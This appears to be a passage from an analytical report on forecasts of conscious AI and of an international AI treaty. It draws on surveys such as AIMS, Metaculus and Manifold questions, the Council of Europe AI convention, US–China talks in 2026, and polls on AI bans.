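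US adults in the 2024 survey gave 2030 as the median year by which conscious AI would be 10% likely. This is close to the AIMS date, so the two samples may not disagree much. Many Americans seem to think conscious AI could come within a few years, but they give a later date when asked for the year it will be 50% likely.

The AIMS respondents also answered the forecasting questions after sections on how people should treat sentient AIs and whether AIs are a threat. Reading dozens of statements about the rights of sentient robots could make such robots seem closer. Pauketat and colleagues noticed a related effect in the first wave. When asked whether sentient AI was possible at all, respondents divided among yes, no and not sure. Asking how many years away it was seems to have hidden a good deal of this doubt, since most of those who gave a number put it within 20 years.

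Respondents may also have used "five years" to mean little more than "soon". In Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, the median estimate in 2023 was five years each for sentient AI, human-level AI and superintelligence. These are very different achievements, and it seems more likely that many respondents had no separate view of each than that they expected all three to arrive together.

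The choice of panel may have contributed a little. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the AIMS questions from two US samples surveyed in late 2024, one from the polling company Ipsos and its partners and one from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. In the Ipsos sample, 17% said that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% in the Prolific sample. That difference alone would move the middle of our line of 100 people by about three places.

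Nobody appears to have asked the same people both questions, so the explanation remains a guess. The year 2050 is still the better figure for when the US public thinks conscious AI is as likely as not, because that is what the respondents were asked.

### Has the public's date moved?

The AIMS reports are unclear about whether timelines for sentient AI shortened between 2021 and 2023. Pauketat and colleagues gave medians of ten years for 2021 and five for 2023, but described the change as a three-year shortening that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues later gave the 2021 median as five years, which would mean the number of years did not change. Sentience Institute told the press that timelines had become significantly shorter.

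A change in the answer codes makes the comparison even less reliable. In 2021, respondents had to type 0 for "never" and −1 for "already"; in 2023, the codes were reversed. Someone who thought AI was already sentient might type 0, meaning zero years from now. In 2021, that answer would have been counted as "never" and left out of the median, but in 2023 it would have been correct. Even a few such mistakes would make the public seem to expect sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021. It is unknown how many people made this mistake.

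Answers to a different question are better evidence that expectations changed. Respondents' estimates of the likelihood of sentient AI within the next 100 years rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release.

Summarising the survey series in 2026, Pauketat and colleagues wrote that the US public expects sentient AI and several other kinds of advanced AI within two to five years. The Institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but that wave's forecasts don't appear to be public yet.

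### Philosophers and consciousness researchers

Consciousness researchers have mostly been asked whether AI can be conscious, not when it will be. Their answers still matter for forecasts, because doubt that conscious AI is possible lowers the probability that it will arrive by any given date.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of philosophers endorsed consciousness in future AI systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 3.39% endorsed it in the AI systems of the time and 82.42% rejected it.

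A newer survey found almost the same pattern. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers collected 247 responses through two consciousness conferences in 2025, mainly for a study of infant consciousness. One question asked which groups contain some conscious members. Fourteen people (6%) selected current AI systems and 97 (39%) selected future ones, according to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026).

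The matching 39% doesn't show that opinion stayed the same while AI advanced, because the two surveys reached different people and the conference survey had no option for undecided respondents. Someone who thought conscious AI quite possible but wasn't prepared to commit could only leave the box empty, so many of those outside the 39% may have been unsure.

This also helps reconcile the figure with Caviola and Saad's panel, whose median probability that digital minds are possible was 90%. The panel probably contained more believers, but the figure is also a share of people who said yes, which isn't directly comparable to a median probability.

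Philosophers of mind were also divided about what consciousness is. Caviola and Saad note that 36% of those in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards functionalism, which leaves room for conscious machines. No other view had as much support.

Francken and colleagues also surveyed consciousness researchers in a 2022 study. Dreksler and colleagues cite it among the evidence that experts think current AI is unlikely to be conscious but don't rule out conscious AI in the future. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites it alongside several other surveys for the slightly stronger claim that a substantial minority of experts and casual observers find it plausible that AI systems are conscious now or could be soon.

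### How many digital minds will be companions?

Caviola and Saad asked participants to imagine the world ten years after the first digital mind and estimate what proportion of digital minds would have a social function, meaning they are designed to interact with humans in a conversational, human-like way, for example through text, audio or video. This category is broader than companionship, since it would also include a conscious tutor or customer service agent.

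The median answer was 10%, but the average was 31% because about a third of participants expected a majority, while most expected a small minority or none. Caviola and Saad aren't sure what divided them. Participants may have disagreed about demand, about whether a good conversational partner needs experience, or about what "social function" meant.

Participants who expected many social digital minds thought that people would want companions and would prefer systems that could explain themselves. Some suggested that subjective experience would make an AI more engaging, and that people would want a conscious AI in certain roles. Participants who expected few thought that digital minds would be more valuable for other work, or that an AI could be a good companion without being conscious. One participant doubted that digital minds would find humans interesting enough to engage with.

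Another argument for a low percentage was that each consumer might want only one companion. Conscious companions could therefore be common even if the percentage is low. In a separate question, the panel's median estimate was that within ten years of the first digital mind, such minds would together match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans. If that meant a trillion minds of roughly human capacity, one conscious companion for every person on Earth would be less than 1% of them.

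The answers also allow a rough estimate of when the first conscious companion will arrive. If a tenth of digital minds have a social function ten years after the first one appears, a conscious companion has probably arrived by then. The panel's median probability of a digital mind reached 50% in 2050, so a conscious companion would become as likely as not sometime in the 2050s, or slightly earlier if the first digital mind is itself a chatbot. Nobody on the panel gave this date. Participants answered the social question on the assumption that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040, and the share with a social function could be different if it came later.

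### Do people think today's chatbots are conscious?

The AIMS median mixes forecasts with beliefs about current systems, because it counts the fifth of respondents in 2023 who thought AI was already sentient as zeros. If the zeros were left out along with the "never" answers, the median would be later and would describe only people who expect sentient AI in the future.

The share of US adults who think sentient AI already exists doesn't seem to be growing quickly. It was about 19% in the 2023 wave and 17% in the Ipsos sample at the end of 2024, in which 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. Not everyone who believed in sentient AI had chatbots in mind. Sentience Institute found in 2023 that 20% of people thought some AI was sentient but only 10% thought ChatGPT was.

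*AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, among others, as evidence that the public is increasingly ready to speak of consciousness in AI systems, but Dreksler and colleagues cite the same study among those that found people sceptical about current systems. Both could be right if belief is still uncommon but growing.

Figures for companion users are harder to find. The closest is Elon University's finding that 36% of them say AI cares about their well-being, but a user might agree because the chatbot asks how they slept, without having any opinion about whether it experiences anything.

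Even a direct question about consciousness might not reveal what users believe, because people sometimes use survey answers to express a loyalty or a feeling. Schaffner and Luks investigated this in a 2018 study of political misinformation that used an inauguration crowd as its example, and *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites their work. A user who says a companion is conscious might likewise mean that the relationship matters to them.

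Pauketat and colleagues found that, of two samples from late 2024, the one in which more people had talked to AI was more sceptical that sentient AI already existed. In the Prolific sample, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the Ipsos sample. Fewer Prolific respondents believed that sentient AI existed, and many more said that it didn't (64% against 45%). The samples also differed in other ways, including education and religion, so this doesn't show that talking to chatbots makes people sceptical.

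In the first AIMS wave in 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure to stories and information about AI predicted seven of the nine forecasting answers, while owning an AI or robotic device had no significant effect on people's forecasts. People may get their expectations about sentient machines more from films and news than from the devices they own, although few of those devices could converse well in 2021.

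The Prolific respondents were slightly more likely to think that sentient AI is possible (41% compared with 35%), even though they were more doubtful about today's AI. A companion user's opinion of today's chatbot is therefore a poor guide to when that user expects a conscious one.

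## What would count as an international AI treaty, and when do forecasters expect one?

By a loose definition, states concluded an international AI treaty in 2024. Metaculus users gave only a 40% chance by 2040 to a treaty that regulates AI development and binds both the United States and China. Public registers record who joined a treaty and when, so the hard part is choosing a definition in advance.

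### The stages of a treaty

Negotiators first adopt a treaty's final text. States then sign it, which shows they intend to join but usually doesn't bind them yet. A state gives its binding consent by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and those states become its parties.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how far apart these stages can be. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, worked on the text for two years before ministers adopted it in May 2024, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Eunews (2024) listed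 ten signatories that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), which describes the convention as the first binding international treaty of its kind.

Ratification has been much slower. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Overheid.nl Treaty Database listed no other ratifications under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

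The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification doesn't count toward those three because the EU isn't a member state, so all three were still missing. After the fifth ratification, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait, according to the Council of Europe. If the fifth came on 10 December 2026, the three months would end on 10 March 2027 and the convention would enter into force on 1 April. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same threshold and entered into force two years and seven months after it opened for signature. The AI convention can match that only if four more signatories ratify it by the end of December 2026, so it will probably take longer.

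Two people asked when there will be an international AI treaty could therefore answer "2024" and "2027 or later" with the same treaty in mind. Manifold's *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, a market on a proposed AI safety treaty, has explicit rules for this. A signature without ratification doesn't count, a ratification counts even if the treaty isn't in force, and the official treaty records settle any doubt. These rules would still leave a problem if applied to the Council of Europe's convention, because its only ratification comes from the EU, which isn't a country.

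### Which states, how binding, and what must it restrict?

A treaty between three small states would be international and binding, but would hardly affect companies in the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are. A Manifold market on AI events in 2026 required a binding agreement with at least three signatories. It excluded the Bletchley Declaration and the similar Seoul Declaration of 2024 because neither is binding. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed the Council of Europe's convention during 2026, so one trader could argue that three countries had signed a binding AI treaty that year, and another could reply that the treaty dates from 2024. Question writers can avoid this dispute by stating whether new signatures on an existing treaty count.

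The word "treaty" has a narrower meaning in US law than in international law. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents also make binding international agreements without that vote, as President Obama did when he joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016. International law treats both kinds of agreement as treaties. A forecasting question that requires Senate approval should get a later date or a lower probability than one that accepts any binding agreement.

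Metaculus requires the treaty to control or monitor AI development. It is debatable whether the Council of Europe's convention does so. The convention covers the whole life cycle of AI systems, including development, but its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which do most of the work on advanced AI. According to the Overheid.nl Treaty Database, Norway and the EU (through its AI Act) have declared that they will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

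The United States has already signed the convention. If China signed it too, both countries would have signed a binding AI treaty, and Metaculus would have to decide whether the convention "controls or monitors" development. If Metaculus decided that it does, the question could resolve years before anyone negotiates limits on advanced AI.

One of the strictest proposals is a halt led by the United States and China, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds the upper limit, because training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Governments would track AI chips, and anyone with more than the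 equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because these can make AI more capable without more chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

### Recent agreements under four definitions

The table applies four increasingly demanding definitions to recent agreements.

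| | Any public agreement between governments | Binding, with at least three signatories | Binding and in force | Binding, signed by the US and China, and controls or monitors AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | yes | no | no | no |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI (2024 and 2025) | yes | no | no | no |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | yes | yes | not yet | no |
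| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | yes | no | no | no |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI (November 2026) | unclear | no | no | no |

None of them comes close to an enforced halt. The United Nations has mostly produced recommendations and discussion forums. The General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI in March 2024, and in August 2025 it set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Its resolutions don't legally require states to restrict AI.

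The 2026 talks between the United States and China are more recent and involve the two most important countries. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical, and neither commits a government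 to limiting AI.

The announcements might still settle some forecasting questions. Under the rules of a Manifold market on US–China talks, near-identical statements count as a joint statement if the governments release them within 24 hours, the statements refer to a common agreement, and senior officials formally endorse them. A forecaster could therefore be right about a joint statement while a treaty was still far off.

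VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that experts expect the two countries to arrange to notify each other of AI incidents, but not to hold talks on comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. If they later made these duties binding, forecasters would disagree about whether the governments were monitoring AI development or only exchanging accident reports.

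Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover best practices for testing advanced models and ways to keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he announced in an interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also described a narrower commitment in the same interview, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

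This understanding would be hard to count as a treaty in a forecasting question. Neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations are "major". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which says Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

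### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus users have forecast a treaty between the United States and China under two similar definitions. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, while *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that both have signed one.

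| | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both countries are party** | | | |
| October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August and October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |
| **Both countries have signed** | | | |
| December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| August 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

The last two Metaculus summaries gave no party figure for 2040. The party question also covered 2025, and in October 2024 Metaculus users gave that part a 1% chance. Metaculus settled it as "No" on 1 January 2025, so each year in the table probably means the start of that year. If so, a treaty that took effect in the summer of 2030 would be too late for the 2030 column.

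Few people made these forecasts. In autumn 2025 the party question had 22 forecasters. The signing question had 19 in January 2025 and 26 by August.

The median date for a signed treaty on Metaculus moved from 2033 in the December 2024 forecasts to 2040 in the August 2025 forecasts. The 2033 date is a linear interpolation between the December figures. The party forecasts had no median date before 2040 in either set of forecasts.

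Some of the gap between the two questions follows from their wording. A consistent forecaster would use

P(both are party by year t) = P(both have signed by year t) × P(both are party by year t, if both have signed by then)

In August 2025, Metaculus showed both sets of forecasts together. Dividing the party forecasts by the signing forecasts implies that, if both countries had signed by the deadline, the chance that the treaty also bound both of them by then would be 62% for 2030 and 63% for 2035. This ignores the unusual case of a country that joins without signing first.

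The wording could plausibly explain the whole gap in August 2025, which was 10 percentage points for 2030 and 15 for 2035, because countries can sign a treaty years before they ratify it. The United States and China signed the Paris Agreement in April 2016 and joined it less than five months later. But they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and didn't ratify it until April 1997. They signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

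The gap in late 2024 is somewhat harder to explain this way. It was 15 points for 2030, 28 for 2035 and 33 for 2040. A forecaster who agreed with both sets of figures would have to think that, if the countries signed a treaty before 2040, it had only a 53% chance of binding both by then. This is possible, given what happened to the test-ban treaty, but the gap for 2035 nearly halved within a year while the wording stayed the same.

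A few new forecasters could have narrowed it. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and with 26 forecasters, the seven most recent forecasts carry about 60% of the total weight. Seven people joined the signing question between January and August 2025. If theirs were the latest forecasts, the weighted median had to fall within their range. News could explain part of the change, because the party forecasts fell too. But the party forecast for 2035 fell only from 30% to 25%, and it should have fallen in proportion, to about 21%, if news had simply made a signed treaty less likely.

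The wording can therefore account for a gap of 10 to 15 points. The larger gaps of late 2024 probably also reflect who was forecasting. All the figures in the table predate the diplomacy of 2026.

### Narrower questions

Most treaty forecasts come from small groups, not from large expert surveys like those on conscious AI. In 2023, Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. About 20 professional forecasters and AI experts took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. Their median forecast was a 16% chance that by 2030 the United States and China would sign a treaty requiring mutual transparency over large AI training runs.

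Such a treaty would also count in the Metaculus signing question, because it would monitor AI development. A forecaster should therefore give the signing question at least as high a probability, and its 26% and 35% for 2030 both exceed the workshop's 16%. The party question's 16% for 2030 matches the workshop's figure by coincidence, because that question covers a broader kind of treaty but requires it to reach a later stage.

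The workshop participants expected an accident to make governments more willing to act. They forecast a 30% chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise. They defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Such a disaster could be fairly small, and they thought one was 80% likely by 2030.

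Several other questions cover particular kinds of agreement:

- In October 2025, 48 forecasters gave a 5% chance in Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), about a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031. Only the United States has to sign, but a general treaty on AI wouldn't count.
- The same month, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new international organisation for AI safety before 2029. Governments can set up an organisation without accepting any limits on AI, which helps to explain the higher figure.
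- In Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty*, 11 forecasters estimated the chance of a treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and the chance if it didn't. They gave 1% and 5%. Metaculus settled the TikTok condition as "Yes" and the treaty as "No", then cancelled the other half of the question, as it normally does when a condition isn't met.

The strictest definition comes from Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. Before 2034, governments would have to halt the training or deployment of the most advanced AI systems beyond some threshold, with enforcement such as inspections, chip controls or penalties. Neither voluntary guidelines nor a ban on autonomous weapons alone would count. In March 2026 the market stood at 23%, with nine traders.

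That looks high next to the Metaculus forecasts. Linear interpolation between the October 2025 figures for 2030 and 2035 gives the same 23% chance that both countries would be party to *any* treaty that controls or monitors AI development by the start of 2034. An enforced halt is much more demanding, so it should be much less likely.

The Manifold rules are looser in two other ways, though. Coordinated national policies count, so governments don't need a treaty, and China doesn't have to agree. A US-led coalition could satisfy the rules by adopting the moratorium and committing to enforce it against other countries through sanctions or export controls, with credible statements about escalation if those failed. A trader might think this more likely than a treaty with China. Still, such a coalition would have to be quite likely to explain the match between the figures, and I wouldn't put much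 weight on 23% from a market with nine traders.

### How long have earlier treaties taken?

Past treaties on weapons and technology provide a rough check on these dates.

| Treaty | First proposed | Signed | In force | From proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1967 | 1972 | 1972 | almost 6 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1983 | 1987 | 1989 | almost 6 years |
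| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | over 11 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1984 | 1993 | 1997 | 13 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1996 | not yet | 72 years so far |

The starting dates involve some judgment. The one for the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, is when the United States presented a full draft, although diplomats had already discussed a ban for years. An earlier starting date would make the process look slower.

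The workshop participants were already considering a US–China treaty in 2023. If an AI treaty moved as fast from then as the two quickest cases did, it would enter into force in 2029. At the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would enter into force in late 2034, and at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 2036.

These dates are for treaties that succeeded, but many proposals never become treaties. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the plan failed. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, and states still haven't concluded one. A forecast therefore has to combine the time a successful treaty takes with the chance that the proposal succeeds.

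If a new treaty took as long as one of the four completed treaties in the table, it would be in force by the start of 2030 in two of the four cases and by the start of 2035 in three. If one in three serious proposals succeeds, the chance of a treaty would then be about 17% by 2030 and 25% by 2035, almost exactly the October 2025 forecasts for the party question. The forecasts therefore don't require an unusually fast treaty, provided that about a third of such proposals succeed. That success rate is invented, and four treaties are a very small sample, so the match doesn't show that the forecasts are right.

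Events since 2023 make the earlier date less likely. By late November 2026, just over three years before the start of 2030, the two governments had announced a dialogue but no treaty negotiations. Formal talks on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty began almost three years before it entered into force. At that pace, talks on an AI treaty would need to start by about February 2027 for it to take effect by the start of 2030. The final negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began about two years before it took effect, and at that pace AI treaty talks could start as late as December 2027.

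The politics aren't encouraging either. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He might not consider a bilateral deal with Xi globalist, but a treaty that controls AI development would be hard to reconcile with the rest of that statement. His successor will take office in January 2029, less than a year before the 2030 deadline. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

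However, Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A serious accident could also speed up a treaty, as the workshop participants expected. But 2026 has already had accidents, including the attack by nearly 700 AI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and the governments have so far agreed on a channel for discussing such incidents but not on limits to AI development. The 16% forecast for 2030 therefore looks somewhat high, while the forecasts for 2035 and 2040 allow time for a change of government and slow negotiations.

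## Does public support for a treaty or a ban tell us when one will come?

Public support for a treaty or a ban is weak evidence of when one will come. Polls on AI policy mostly measure what people want, and few measure what they expect governments to do. No published poll of the public appears to include a question about the year in which an international AI agreement will come.

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 survey in which 74% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Someone could give that answer whether they expect an AI treaty in 2030, in 2060 or never. They might not want a treaty at all, since the government could regulate AI more through national laws.

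The AIMS survey asked US adults about global bans. Anthis and colleagues report that in a mid-2023 wave of 1,099 people, 69.5% supported a ban on developing sentience in AI, 64.4% supported a ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI, and 69.1% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The survey also asked people to forecast when sentient AI would arrive and how humans would treat it, but the published results don't include a forecast of whether any ban would be adopted.

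These answers are more than three years old. They predate the AI incidents of 2026 and the talks between the United States and China, so they may not reflect opinion today.

### One ban, two very different results

Even in 2023 and 2024, it was hard to say whether Americans wanted to ban conscious AI. Two surveys about a year apart gave nearly opposite answers:

| | AIMS | Dreksler and colleagues |
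|---|---|---|
| Proposal | "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" | "Governments should ban the development and deployment of AI systems with subjective experience" |
| Answers offered | six levels of agreement with no midpoint, plus "no opinion" | five levels with a midpoint, plus "I don't know" |
| US adults who agreed | 57.7% in 2021; 61.5% and 69.5% in two waves in 2023 | 31% in May 2024 |

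In the 2024 survey, 41% of US adults disagreed with a ban. Among AI researchers, 66% disagreed and 15% agreed.

The midpoint answer in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues can explain at most part of the gap between its result and those of AIMS. AIMS had no midpoint, so respondents without a firm view had to lean one way or choose "no opinion". In the Dreksler survey, 21% of the public neither agreed nor disagreed with the ban and 7% said they didn't know. Even if everyone in those two groups had agreed, support would have reached only 59%, which is below both AIMS results from 2023. If they had divided in the same proportion as everyone else, it would have been about 43%.

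Some Americans apparently want companies to refrain from building AI with subjective experience but don't want governments to force them. Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI developers should never build such systems, and 41% of the public agreed while 31% disagreed, nearly the reverse of the answers on the government ban. Each respondent saw a random seven of 14 statements, so the people who answered the two questions should be comparable.

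The word "global" may have raised support in AIMS. A person who worries that other countries would carry on regardless could reasonably oppose a national ban but support a global one. The AIMS definition of sentience also mentions suffering, and people may be more willing to ban machines that can suffer than machines that can see colours.

The rest of the questionnaire probably matters as well. The two AIMS waves in 2023 asked about the same sentience ban only months apart, yet support was eight points higher in the second. Support for bans on robot-human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans also rose by about five points each. Anthis and colleagues point out that the second wave asked more about risks to humans, though the later date and chance could also have contributed. Between 2021 and the first wave of 2023, support for the sentience ban had risen by less than four points, which narrowly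 missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.

Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever they are asked. In 2023, Sentience Institute reported that 71% of US adults supported government regulation to slow AI development, but when it asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed such regulation. These figures add up to 108%, so at least some of the support depended on the question's wording. Both surveys asked people to agree or disagree with the ban, so this tendency can't explain the gap by itself, but it may have had more effect in AIMS, which offered no midpoint.

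Some changes of wording have little effect on the answers. Support for the six-month pause was 69.1% when AIMS presented it with its supporters' arguments and 65.9% when AIMS presented it from its critics' point of view. Americans' general unease about AI may be fairly stable, while their support for a particular measure depends on the details. Some of the AIMS results fit this explanation. In 2023, the five proposed bans on developing new technologies each had between 61% and 73% support. Sentience Institute suggests that support for two of them, on robot-human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans, may partly reflect a general fear of advanced AI. Global bans meant to protect AI systems, such as one on using sentient AIs for labour without their consent, had only 48% to 56% support.

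Many people who didn't want a ban still wanted regulation. In the 2024 survey, 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate AI with subjective experience immediately, more than twice the share who wanted a ban. A treaty could prohibit such systems, limit them or merely require countries to report on them, and people who support one of these wouldn't necessarily support the others.

Experienced observers can misjudge public opinion badly. Before the first wave of the AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues asked researchers and forecasting-platform users to predict the results. The median forecaster expected 24.4% of Americans to support a ban on sentient AI, but 57.7% did.

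### Wanting and expecting

Researchers have studied how wishes relate to expectations in elections, where the result soon shows who was right. In *Forecasting Elections*, Rothschild and Wolfers (2011) compared whom people said they would vote for with who they thought would win in US presidential elections since 1952. The leading candidate differed between the two questions in 77 state-level races. The candidate people expected to win won 60 of these races, and the candidate with more support in the poll won the other 17.

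Rothschild and Wolfers attribute this to what voters know about other people. A voter who reports their own choice tells the pollster about one vote, but a voter who predicts the winner also draws on conversations with friends, relatives and colleagues. In their model, the predictions were about as informative as if each respondent had polled 20 friends.

This advantage would mostly disappear in a poll about an AI treaty. Friends are useful in forecasting an election because they vote in it. Someone who asked 20 friends about AI could learn a good deal about public opinion, but very little about what the US and Chinese governments would accept. Elections also have a known date, whereas a treaty might never come.

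People also tend to expect what they hope for. *When Prophecy Bends* (Granberg and Brent, 1983) examined surveys from eight US presidential elections between 1952 and 1980, and found that people who expected their preferred candidate to win outnumbered those who expected a loss by about four to one. This isn't necessarily irrational, because people's friends often share their politics, and a voter who judges by their friends' views will tend to overestimate their own side's support.

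In a close election, the two sides' hopes largely cancel out. If half the voters support each candidate and 80% of each half expect their own side to win, the whole group is evenly divided about the winner. But suppose that 70% of the public wants a treaty and the same pattern applies. Then the share who expect one is

(70% × 80%) + (30% × 20%) = 62%

A newspaper could report that most people expect a treaty, although nobody in this example knows anything about the negotiations.

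It is far from certain that the four-to-one pattern would apply. Many people who want limits on AI probably want them because they distrust those in charge. Sentience Institute reports that people in AIMS trusted governments less than they trusted AI companies, engineers or the systems' output, even though 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development. Someone with those views could badly want a treaty but expect governments not to agree on one. Pollsters would have to ask the same people both questions to find out which tendency is stronger.

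### What do policy specialists say?

Brandt and Segal's survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked how coherent respondents expected AI governance to be in 2035. It collected 362 responses from the Council's members and partner institutes abroad between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents answered with a slider that ran from all major countries following common rules with enforcement to each running its own competing system.

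On a scale where 100 means fully coherent, the median answer was 29, and more than 80% of respondents answered below 50, so most don't expect a comprehensive global regime by 2035. But a median of 29 doesn't mean a 29% chance of a treaty, because respondents could give the same answer while expecting either a narrow but binding deal between the United States and China, with little agreement on anything else, or loose cooperation with no treaty.

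The survey also asked what was most likely to lead to a binding multilateral agreement, and the most common answer was a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. We can't infer from this how likely respondents think that route is to succeed, because someone who gives any binding agreement a 2% chance by 2035 can still name its most likely cause.

More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, while 53% thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. Of those who gave a location, 84% lived in North America, so the results mainly reflect North American views.

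The Institute for Security and Technology, another US think tank, surveyed a more specialised group with support from the Future of Life Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Of the respondents, 61% thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% were opposed and 17% were unsure. Most of the rest gave conditional support. Some doubted that governments could design or enforce such agreements, and others wanted non-binding norms first.

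That support is for negotiations about weapons, which is narrower than support for a general AI treaty. Fewer of the same respondents, 44%, rated international coordination as an effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe. This was the lowest figure for any measure on the list, compared with 79% for testing and evaluating models. The low rating could mean that respondents doubt governments will coordinate, or that they doubt coordination would help even if governments managed it.

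Tkeshelashvili and colleagues noticed that across the survey, respondents wanted more safeguards but had little confidence that institutions were ready to provide them. These specialists, at least, don't seem to assume they will get the safeguards they want.

The preferences of national security practitioners and policymakers are probably better evidence about a future agreement than the public's, because some of them may help to shape US policy. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the group included former under secretaries, retired generals and many people still in government. But the survey doesn't show what Chinese officials want. It also closed on 15 July 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and the attack may have changed some minds.

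### Can support make a treaty more likely?

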